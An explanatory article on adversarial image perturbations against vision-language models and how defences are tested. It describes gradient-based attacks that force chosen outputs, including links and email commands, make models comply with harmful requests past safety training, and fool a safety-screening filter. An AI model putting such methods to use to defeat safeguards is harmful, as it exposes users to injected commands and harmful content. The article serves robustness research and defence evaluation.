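# Defences against adversarial image perturbations in multimodal models

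## How a small change to an image misleads a vision-language model

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels of an image, computed to make a machine-learning model err. Researchers first studied these perturbations in image classifiers, more than a decade ago, and now study them in vision-language models (VLMs), which process images and text together. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about X-rays and operate web browsers. A perturbed photograph that looks ordinary to a person can lead a VLM to describe a different scene, output a sentence the attacker chose, or answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Some defences alter or clean the image before the model processes it, or correct the vector that the model computes from it. Others train the model on attacked images or try to detect the attack. Judging any of these defences requires knowing how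 the attack works and how badly undefended models fail.

### From pixels to an answer

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, called an embedding, and both kinds of vector lie in the same space. Training on 400 million pairs of images and captions pulled the embeddings of matching pairs together. To classify a photograph, a user writes one sentence per class ("A photo of a dog", "A photo of a cat"), and CLIP compares the image's embedding u with each sentence's embedding v by cosine similarity:

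cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity between an image vector and a sentence vector is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP picks the class whose sentence has the highest similarity to the image. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) explains that the image encoder alone defines the classifier, because the sentences stay fixed. An attacker only has to turn the image vector away from the right sentence and towards a wrong one.

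A large vision-language model (LVLM) writes text instead of choosing among classes. LLaVA-1.5, which is often tested in this research, reuses CLIP's image encoder, which cuts the picture into patches and computes a vector for each. A projection layer converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words, so that it can process them in one sequence with the user's question. The language model then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, basing each on the image, the question and the tokens so far. Developers often freeze the image encoder while they train the rest, so the LVLM inherits the encoder's weaknesses.

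Newer models connect the parts differently. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token and passes four streams of image tokens to the language model, one at its input and three into its early layers. In Llama 3.2 Vision, an adapter gives the language model access to the image features through cross-attention. In all these designs, the language model receives the image only through the encoder. The encoder held only 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in the four open models attacked in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026), so an attacker who works on the encoder alone avoids most of the computation needed to attack the whole model.

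### The attacker's problem

Let x be the image, as a list of values between 0 and 1, δ the perturbation, q the question and y the correct answer. The attacker accepts a limit on the size of δ, the perturbation budget ε, and solves:

maximise L(f(x + δ, q), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and all values of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here f is the model and L is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from y.

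Two ways of measuring δ are common. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 4/255 lets each red, green or blue value move by at most 4 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image, about 1.6% of the range. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on it restricts the total change, but an attacker may concentrate much of that change in a few pixels.

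How visible a perturbation is depends on the attack method as well as the budget. Schlarmann and colleagues call 2/255 completely imperceptible and say that an attentive user could notice 4/255. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a test at 16/255 in which participants judged between 30% and 84% of attacked images to be altered, depending on the method. Many papers that use this budget call the change imperceptible, which is a generous description.

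A linear model shows how small changes to many pixel values can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose the score is the weighted sum w · x, where x contains the image's pixel values, and each value can change by at most ε. The score rises most when every value changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the increase is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If the mean absolute weight is 0.001, the absolute weights sum to about 150.5, so an ε of 4/255 can raise the score by about 2.4. If the score is the natural logarithm of the odds between two classes, those odds change roughly tenfold, although no value changes by more than 1.6% of its range.

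Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. With weights of equal magnitude, moving each value by ε up or down at random typically shifts the score by about 0.006, which is about 390 times less (the square root of 150,528) than when every change pushes the score in the same direction. Real models behave the same way. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (Banerjee and Saifuddin, 2026) compared computed perturbations with random noise inside the same 4/255 bound. Noise changed LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The computed perturbation lowered it by 16 points on questions about objects and 21 on questions about relations between them, such as which of two things is on the left.

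Neural networks are not linear, so the attacker approximates them as linear near the current image, takes a small step and approximates again. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, does this. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, describe its use on a VLM, which comes to the following:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
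2. Run the model on the current image and question, and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, leaving the model's weights as they are.
4. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
5. Project: return any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to that limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of iterations.

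In symbols, x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t)))], where Π is the projection. With a budget of 4 and a step of 1, a value that starts at 120 out of 255 would reach 125 after five upward steps, but the projection holds it at 124. For an L2 budget, the method follows the gradient itself, rescaled to the step length, and shrinks the whole perturbation if its L2 norm exceeds the budget.

PGD searches for the worst perturbation but may miss it. A failed attack can mean that the model is robust, or that the search was too short, used a poor loss function or got stuck in a local optimum. This ambiguity affects nearly every robustness figure in the field.

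### What the attacker wants and knows

The easiest goal for an attacker is to cause any wrong answer. The attacker can maximise the loss on the correct answer, as above, or push the encoder's features away from those of the clean image, which requires neither the question nor the language model.

Forcing an exact output is harder. The attacker picks a target text y* and minimises

−Σ log P(y*ₜ | x + δ, q, y*₁ … y*ₜ₋₁),

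the loss on each target token given the target tokens before it. (Supplying the earlier target tokens, instead of letting the model generate its own, goes by the name of teacher forcing.) The targets that Schlarmann and colleagues tested include a link to a website, advice to sell one's stocks and a command to send an email. The victim here is an honest user who hands the model an image from the web. Some attackers ask for a meaning instead of a string, and try to make the model describe a second picture of their choice.

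The remaining goal is to make the model comply with a harmful request. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) expresses this as maximising the probability that the output contains forbidden content. In this case the user is usually the attacker, and the perturbation is meant to get past the model's safety training.

An adversarial image optimised for one question may fail when the user asks a different one. *Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used projected gradient descent (PGD) to make InternVL-2.5 give a fixed reply, and the attack succeeded in 93% of cases when the user asked the question used in the optimisation. With questions unrelated to the image, its success rate fell to 3.5%, while the paper's own method, which also forces the language model's attention onto the image tokens, still reached 96%. A defence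 that stops only the first attack therefore gives less protection than it appears to.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the goal. In a transfer attack, the attacker has only a substitute model, computes the perturbation on it, and hopes that it also works on the target. This is the usual attack against commercial models with secret weights. A white-box attacker has the target's weights and gradients. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and computes the perturbation against the model and defence together. LVLMs have their own intermediate case between transfer and white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the vision encoder but not the language model. This case is realistic because many products build on public encoders.

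### How researchers score an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unattacked images. Robust accuracy is the share on attacked images, and it means little unless it is reported with the attack and its perturbation budget. The usual measure for captions is CIDEr, which compares the model's wording with several human captions and gives more weight to phrases that are rare across the dataset. A CIDEr score can exceed 100 because it is not a percentage.

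Papers define attack success rate differently. *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models* (Paredes La Torre, 2026) tests two VLMs as shoppers in a simulated web store where one product image is perturbed. Its reported success rate is 100% minus the rate of correct purchases, so it includes mistakes the model would make without an attack. LLaVA-1.5 bought the right item in 90.2% of trials on clean images, so by this measure an attack with no effect would have a success rate of nearly 10%. The drop in accuracy from clean to attacked images is a fairer measure.

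Scoring free-form descriptions requires a judge, usually another language model. Zhang and colleagues set a strict test in which the model must name the target object, confirm that it is present and deny that the original object is present. They did not check their judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, against human ratings.

### How undefended models fare

Without a defence, CLIP has almost no resistance to adversarial perturbations. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, a survey by Fu and Zhang (2026), reports that ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) at 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image can record, cut a mid-sized CLIP model's average accuracy over nine datasets from about 60% to about 2%. On pet breeds, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 1.0%.

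LVLMs built on CLIP also fail badly under strong attacks. With full access to LLaVA-1.5-7B, Schlarmann and colleagues reduced its CIDEr score on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, from 115.5 to 4.0 at 2/255. OpenFlamingo, which joins the same encoder to a different language model, fell from 79.7 to 1.5. At 2/255, they also made LLaVA produce the attacker's exact string for every combination of 25 images and six target strings. Those attacks took 10,000 iterations per image, and attacks with 500 iterations succeeded much less often.

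The table adds later results on other architectures, including two from *PA-Attack* (2026), which presents an attack on the vision encoder alone. Figures are percentages of correct answers, or of correct purchases for the shopping test.

| Model | Test | Access | Budget (L-infinity) | Clean | Attacked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VQAv2, questions about photographs | full model | 2/255 | 74.5 | 2.9 | Schlarmann and colleagues |
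| LLaVA-1.5-13B | VQAv2 | full model | 2/255 | 87.4 | 80.4 | Fox and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | VQAv2 | full model | 4/255 | 42.8 | 32.4 | Fox and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | GQA, objects and relations | encoder | 4/255 | 63.1 | 42.8 | Banerjee and Saifuddin |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | GQA | encoder | 4/255 | 56.3 | 42.2 | Banerjee and Saifuddin |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | ReXVQA, chest X-rays | encoder | 4/255 | 76.4 | 17.4 | Banerjee and Saifuddin |
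| MedGemma (27B) | ReXVQA | encoder | 4/255 | 85.9 | 74.1 | Banerjee and Saifuddin |
| InternVL2-8B | RealWorldQA | encoder | 8/255 | 62.5 | 43.4 | *PA-Attack* |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | RealWorldQA | encoder | 8/255 | 73.3 | 57.0 | *PA-Attack* |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | shopping agent | full model (PGD) | 16/255 | 90.2 | 46.2 | Paredes La Torre |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | shopping agent | full model (PGD) | 16/255 | 98.3 | 92.3 | Paredes La Torre |

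The top two rows show how much the attack method can affect the result. Two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 were tested on the same dataset at the same budget, and one falls to 2.9% while the other stays at 80.4%. Model size and scoring rules also differ, but the search is the more likely explanation. Fox and colleagues ran five PGD steps at this budget. Schlarmann and colleagues ran a chain of attacks with 100 iterations each, against several correct answers in turn, and added targeted attacks on the examples that survived. Fox and colleagues also tested a budget of 255/255, which permits any image, and LLaVA still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. A search with that much freedom should have lowered accuracy much further, even though some questions are easy to guess without the picture.

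The paper's main finding, that Llama 3.2 Vision loses less accuracy than LLaVA as the perturbation budget grows, is weak evidence about how architecture affects robustness. The Llama baseline adds to the doubt because the model scored only 42.8% on clean images, while Meta reports 75.2%. The paper attributes this gap mainly to its own set-up.

The L2 results of Banerjee and Saifuddin call for similar caution. They chose an L2 budget large enough to contain every perturbation that the L-infinity budget allows, yet their ten-step L2 attack lowered LLaVA's GQA score by 9 points, while the L-infinity attack lowered it by 20. An ideal search over the larger set would do at least as well on the loss it optimises, so the smaller drop may reflect an imperfect search.

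In the shopping test, the attacks harmed LLaVA far more than Qwen2.5-VL. PGD lowered LLaVA's score by 44 points and Qwen's by 6. A third attack, computed on four CLIP encoders without access to either target, lowered LLaVA's score by 57 points and Qwen's by 14. But those encoders included CLIP ViT-L/14, the type LLaVA uses, whereas Qwen2.5-VL has its own vision encoder, so the attack was computed on models much more similar to LLaVA than to Qwen. Surprisingly, this attack did more damage to both models than PGD did, despite having less access. An attacker with the full weights can also run the CLIP attack, which suggests that the white-box searches stopped well short of the worst case.

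Stronger attacks narrow the gap between models. In *Attention Hijacking*, by Wang and colleagues, PGD forced a fixed reply from LLaVA-1.5 in 69% of cases and from Qwen2.5-VL in only 27%. An attack with a better optimiser reached 99% and 86%. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had introduced this attack after plain PGD failed to control LLaVA's output precisely. The attack replaces PGD's sign steps and hard clipping with a smooth formulation. In that paper, it produced the chosen text in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the prompt, across LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL.

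The choice of target also affects whether an attack succeeds. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) reports a white-box attempt to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B produce the caption "A coconut." at 16/255. It worked on 38 of 200 images and failed at the opening stage on 153. Zhang and colleagues, also with full access, gave the optimiser a whole target picture and matched the image tokens position by position. At 8/255, half the budget, 66% of their attacks on Qwen2.5-VL passed the strict test. At 4/255, 33% passed on Qwen2.5-VL and 38% on Qwen3-VL, while both models reported the target object as present in about 80% of cases. They argue that models had appeared robust at such budgets because earlier attacks were too weak. Yet the same method did not converge on LLaVA-1.5 within 500 steps, so which model looks more robust depends partly on the attack.

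Making a model produce a chosen wrong description is still harder than making it produce any wrong description. Zini and colleagues attacked through the encoder alone, with a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), and got wrong descriptions in at least 93% of cases from each of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Granite-Vision, FastVLM and Phi-3.5-Vision. The descriptions matched a randomly chosen target picture in 41% of cases for Granite-Vision, 26% for FastVLM, 9% for Qwen and 2% for Phi. Zini and colleagues consider Phi highly robust to targeted attacks, but this probably overstates its robustness, since the optimiser of Wang, Wang and colleagues easily controlled the related Phi-3.

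Early tests on harmful requests used large perturbation budgets. When Schlarmann and colleagues paired 40 harmful prompts with an image, LLaVA-1.5 complied with 12 if the image was unperturbed, 24 at 16/255 and 36 at 64/255. *Attention!*, by Wang and colleagues, later reported compliance with most such requests from four open models at 4/255. A separate safety filter is also vulnerable if it processes the image. Fox and colleagues cite Meta's own test of Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model that screens conversations for harmful content, in which PGD at 8/255 raised its misclassification rate for such content from 21% to 70%.

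## How a defence is tested against an attacker who knows it

Running a defended model on images that fool the undefended one and counting the correct answers is the easiest way to test a defence, but it gives little evidence of robustness. PGD fitted those perturbations to the undefended model f. Adding a preprocessing step g changes the function to f(g(x)), and this test includes no search for perturbations that fool the new function. Accuracy may therefore recover even if new perturbations of the same size would work as well as the old ones did.

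An adaptive attack looks for the new ones. It solves:

maximise L(f(g(x + δ)), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An attacker who knows the defence includes it in the function they optimise. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) require the attacker to design the attack after the defender has fully specified the defence. In their white-box setting, the attacker knows the weights, the defence and the distribution of any random numbers, but not the particular values drawn. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can revise the attack.

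Even an adaptive attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better search might find more errors. Evaluators should therefore run several attacks and count an image as robust only if every attack on it fails. For example, if one attack succeeds on 50 of 100 images and a second succeeds on the other 50, robust accuracy is 50% against each attack alone but 0% against an attacker who can try both.

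### Gradient masking and how evaluators get round it

PGD increases the loss by following its gradient. Anything that makes the gradient zero, wrong or erratic can cause PGD to fail, even though images that fool the model still exist within the budget. This is called gradient masking, and it makes a defence look stronger than it is. Athalye and colleagues trace it to three usual sources.

**Non-differentiable steps.** JPEG compression rounds numbers. A rounded value stays constant under a tiny change to the input and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence when computing the output, but substitutes a smooth, similar function when computing the gradient. If the defence returns nearly the image it received, so that g(x) ≈ x, the substitute can be the identity function:

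∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x)

The attacker compresses the image, works out which change to the compressed version would raise the loss, and applies that change to the original. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

The choice of attack greatly changed the measured accuracy of thermometer encoding, which converts each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Its developers measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at a budget of about 8/255, but BPDA reduced this to 0%. When the developers added adversarial training (training on attacked images), they measured 80%. BPDA reduced that to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

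**Randomness.** If a defence resizes or crops the image at random, a gradient computed for one draw may be useless for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over many draws:

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

Here t is the random transformation and t₁ … tₙ are n independent draws of it. One defence resized and padded images at random, and its developers had dismissed an attack over many draws as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model erred all ten times it was tested.

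Some defences run an optimisation or a generative model for many steps before classifying the image. When computing gradients, these steps act like a very deep network, in which gradients can vanish or explode. An attacker can address this directly by differentiating through the whole pipeline anyway, if memory and numerical precision allow.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tests a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it over ten steps with a learned model. The defence's developers had used BPDA, treating those steps as the identity function in the backward pass, and reported 69.7% robust accuracy. An attack using exact gradients, averaged over 200 random draws, reduced this to 33.7%. BPDA is therefore a fallback, because a crude approximation can make a defence look more robust than it is. Purification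 with diffusion models also removes noise in many steps, and raises the same difficulty on a larger scale.

### What AutoAttack standardises

With PGD, the evaluator must choose a step size, a loss and a number of iterations, and poor choices make a defence look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and fixes these choices in advance.

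Two of the four use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that starts with a step of 2ε. When progress stalls, it halves the step and returns to the best point found so far. One of the two maximises cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. When the model is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of cross-entropy can round to zero. A developer can cause this, even by accident, with a model whose class scores are all very large, and the large scores do not change a single decision. The other Auto-PGD attack therefore builds on a loss that ignores scale, the difference of logits ratio:

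DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), with the maximum over all classes i other than y

In this ratio, z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest class scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged. The remaining attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times per image.

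Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not a definitive one.

AutoAttack standardises the search, but the evaluator still decides which function to attack. Running it on the model without the defence and passing the resulting images to the defended model is a weak transfer test. Croce and colleagues point out that AutoAttack does not try to increase the model's confidence in a wrong answer once it finds one, so its images may lie only just across the decision boundary, where a small correction can bring them back. By default it also returns the clean image when it finds no successful perturbation, so if the model is already fairly robust without the defence, most of the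 "attacked" images in the test are clean.

SODEF is a defence that adds a layer based on differential equations to a robust classifier. AutoAttack images computed on the classifier alone left SODEF with 60.9% accuracy. Auto-PGD images were also computed on the classifier alone, but each was optimised to produce a high loss. They reduced SODEF's accuracy to 52.2%, slightly below the classifier's own 53.9% under AutoAttack.

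*Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier defence for CLIP called TTC, which adds its own perturbation to each suspicious image. TTC kept 21.4% accuracy under ten steps of PGD and 22.0% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes an improved PGD, so it should be at least as effective as ten plain steps against the same function. The perturbations were therefore probably computed on undefended CLIP. The paper's own defence, DOC, did lose more under AutoAttack (25.9% accuracy, against 31.0% under PGD), but the paper describes no attack that differentiates through DOC.

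### Three rounds of re-evaluation

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients, and adaptive attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The two defences whose claims held up both used adversarial training.

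Developers responded by testing more carefully, and by 2020 they were testing nearly every new defence with an adaptive attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then selected thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and circumvented all of them in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Most of the defences added no robustness, as the attacks reduced their accuracy to that of an undefended baseline. The attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without redesigning it for their own. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. When they contacted the developers before publication, all but one group replied and accepted the results.

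The 2022 study by Croce and colleagues is the most relevant to VLMs because it re-evaluated nine defences that act at inference, as many CLIP defences do. The table lists the eight it tested on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, with accuracy in percent. "Model alone" is the robust accuracy of the same classifier without the defence, and the last column is the inference time relative to that classifier.

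| Defence | Reported | Re-evaluated | Model alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Hedge Defense | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Purification in one gradient step | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| AID-Purifier | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Reversal by contrastive learning | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
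| Score-based purification | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

Four of the defences weakened an already robust classifier. Anti-adversary, which strengthens the classifier's first guess, had no effect on its robustness. Several of the high reported figures came almost entirely from the underlying adversarially trained classifier. Score-based purification, which uses ten denoising steps, is the exception. It raised a model's robustness from zero to 33.7%, although adversarial training alone does better with a fraction of the computation at run time.

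### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, is a more recent example of a masked defence that looked convincing. The paper proposed a classifier that processes several copies of an image at different resolutions. The classifier shrinks each copy, adds noise, enlarges it and adds noise again, with random shifts in position, contrast and colour. It then takes class predictions from several earlier layers of the network as well as the last.

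An operation called CrossMax combines these predictions. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so no layer can dominate by being overconfident. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest score any layer gave that class from every layer's score for it. The final score for a class is its third-highest value across the layers. A perturbation should therefore have to mislead several layers at once to fool the classifier.

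The defence did well under AutoAttack, and its gradients also seemed to carry useful information. When an attacker optimised an image towards "cat", the changes looked like parts of a cat, as they often do with robust models.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking in this defence. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, which mostly disappeared when they fixed or averaged the defence's random draws. As a sanity test, they also rebuilt the final layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial version nearby, then ran the attack from the original evaluation. The attack found such a version only 60% of the time.

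The adaptive attack replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed perturbations on the resulting model, which was easier to attack, and transferred them to the real one. It then added expectation over transformation (EOT), more steps and a different loss. The table gives percentage accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255, on 100 test images per dataset, for versions without adversarial training. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so random guessing would score about 1%.

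| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD, computed without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same with EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same with more steps and draws and a new loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this and a second team's attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The first version of the re-evaluation also had an error. It chained several attack stages and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output rather than from the original image, so the total change could grow well past the limit of 8/255. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, documented perturbations of up to 160/255 and argued that the defence kept non-trivial robustness against attacks within the limit. The figures above come from the corrected version,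 which credits Fort with finding the bug. They partly support his argument, since 11% and 14% are more than an undefended model would usually keep, but most of the original 62% and 48% is gone. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues now recommend saving the final images to disk and checking them with a separate program.

### Warning signs in a results table

A reader can spot some failed evaluations without running code, because certain results are impossible if the attack is close to the worst case.

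Accuracy under the worst-case attack cannot exceed accuracy on clean images, because the attacker can always choose δ = 0 and leave the image unchanged. Yet on PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images, Jiang and colleagues report that DOC scored 62.4% on images attacked at 1/255 and 53.5% on clean ones, so the attack did less damage than leaving the images unchanged. This is probably because the attack uses the true label to push the image away from the correct class. With only two classes, a defence that pushes the image back can reach the right answer, even where CLIP was close to guessing on the clean image.

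**Robust accuracy should fall as the budget grows.** A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, and with no limit the attacker can swap in a different picture. Yet *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025), which introduced TTC, reports robust accuracy of 12.2% at 1/255 and 13.6% at 4/255 on EuroSAT satellite images, and 28.8% and 28.5% on CIFAR-10. These comparisons are imperfect because the defence used five steps at the larger budget and only two at the smaller. The unlimited-budget test of LLaVA by Fox and colleagues is a starker example.

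A white-box attacker can also run substitute-model and query-only attacks, so if either kind lowers accuracy more than the white-box attack did, the white-box attack was too weak. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy against its developers' white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial images computed on a different model. With Anti-adversary, an attack that used only the predicted label lowered accuracy from the reported 79.2% to 66.6%. The shopping-agent experiment described earlier has the same problem.

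Two further signs are single-step attacks that outperform iterative ones, and random noise that fools the model where gradient-based attacks fail. The absence of these signs is only weak evidence that a defence works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist of common evaluation flaws by Carlini and colleagues, describes its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient".

### Attackers who do not know the defence

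Many developers of CLIP defences reply that adaptive testing assumes the attacker knows too much. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) attacks undefended CLIP and argues that this is realistic because the model is public but an attacker cannot know what an operator does to images at inference. Xing and colleagues make the same assumption in their main results.

Someone who posts a perturbed image online may hope to fool any product built on CLIP, without targeting a particular operator. A step that disrupts such perturbations and takes little compute is useful even if a determined attacker could get past it. Other attackers know something about the defence but lack the weights. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) studied nine defences against this kind of attacker, because one that fails against a white-box attacker might still hold against a weaker one.

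But accuracy measured this way depends on the attacker not knowing the defence. Once a defence is published and widely used, attackers can include it in their optimisation. Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker send queries and know the architecture and training method. *Beyond False Stability* calls its test "white-box" even though the attacker has full access to CLIP and none to the defence, which is confusing.

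An attack can be strong even if the attacker doesn't know about the defence. Athalye and colleagues evaded one proposed detector without using any knowledge of it, by increasing the model's confidence in the wrong answer. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) finds that existing test-time defences for CLIP degrade sharply as attacks get stronger.

TTC would take a lot of work to test properly. It starts from random noise, uses a threshold to decide whether to intervene, and then runs several optimisation steps, so all three sources of masking may be present. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can circumvent test-time defences. In an appendix, they formulate an attack on TTC that approximates the defensive optimisation with a single step, but they do not report TTC's accuracy under it. *ATAC* (2025), another test-time defence for CLIP, reports some robustness to adaptive attacks designed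 by its own developers.

Independent re-evaluations of VLM defences from 2025 and 2026, comparable to the three studies of image classifiers, are hard to find. Most published robustness figures for these defences therefore come from their developers. In the three classifier studies, developers' figures often fell by half or more when someone else designed the attack.

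## Compressing, resizing and adding noise to the image

The simplest defences alter the image before the model processes it. An operator can compress the file as a JPEG, shrink it, crop it, blur it, reduce its colour depth or add random noise. None of these changes requires training, and they can be used with any model. PGD fits a perturbation to exact pixel values, so altering those values might destroy it. The content of the image is less sensitive to small changes, and a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after mild compression.

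### How each alteration affects a perturbation

JPEG compression splits the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It divides each pattern's strength by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Fine patterns mostly have larger steps than coarse ones. For brightness, the standard steps run from 10 to 121 at quality 50 and from 2 to 24 at quality 90. A noise-like perturbation that moves every brightness value by 4 typically changes each pattern's strength by about 4. In most photographs the finest patterns have strengths near zero. At quality 90, a step of 24 rounds any strength below 12 to zero, which removes the perturbation from these patterns. Most of the perturbation survives in the coarse patterns, where the step is 2 or 3.

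Shrinking and blurring replace each pixel value with a weighted average of nearby values, so opposite changes in adjacent pixels cancel. In the linear model described earlier, a perturbation of 4/255 raised the score by about 2.4. If the model's weights are equal in size and their signs vary at random from pixel to pixel, replacing each two-by-two block with its average leaves a quarter of that increase, about 0.6. Resizing and cropping also shift the image relative to the encoder's fixed grid of patches, so a change computed for one patch falls partly in the next.

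Reducing the colour depth has limited effect because the total change, averaged over many pixels, stays about the same. With three bits per colour, each value moves to the nearest of eight levels, which lie about 36 steps apart on the 255-step scale. A change of 4 steps crosses a rounding threshold in only about one case in nine, but when it does, the value changes by 36. Random noise does not cancel a perturbation in a linear model, because the two effects add and the noise contributes almost nothing. Noise helps only because real networks are not linear, so a perturbation that depends on a precise combination of values may stop working once the noise has changed them all.

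These alterations also remove genuine detail. JPEG rounding blurs the edges of small letters, three-bit colour can merge pale grey print with white paper, and a crop may cut off the line of a form that contains the answer. Documents are especially vulnerable because their text is often small. A page with 50 lines of text, shrunk to the 336 pixels of height that LLaVA-1.5 accepts, has fewer than seven pixels per line before any defence is applied. Published tests seldom cover documents and mostly use photographs of objects, which these defences should damage less, although strong noise is harmful even there. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, lowered LLaVA-1.5's share of acceptable captions from 92% to 69% and its accuracy on a ten-class test from 92.4% to 80.4%.

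### Measurements on vision-language models

Two experiments with similar alterations had very different results. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) attacks Qwen-VL to make it comply with harmful requests. *PrivMark* (2026) uses a perturbation for a benign purpose, to make LLaVA-1.5 refuse to extract private information from someone's photograph, but it also tests whether the effect survives processing. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the perturbation had the intended effect.

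| Alteration | Qwen-VL complies (*Seeing No Evil*) | LLaVA-1.5 refuses (*PrivMark*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 72.7 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 6.0 | 44.8 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 6.0 | 23.7 |
| Resize to 0.9× | 10.0 | 71.2 |
| Blur, 3 by 3 pixels | 9.0 | – |
| Noise, σ = 0.02 | 91.0 | – |
| Noise, σ = 0.05 | 19.0 | – |

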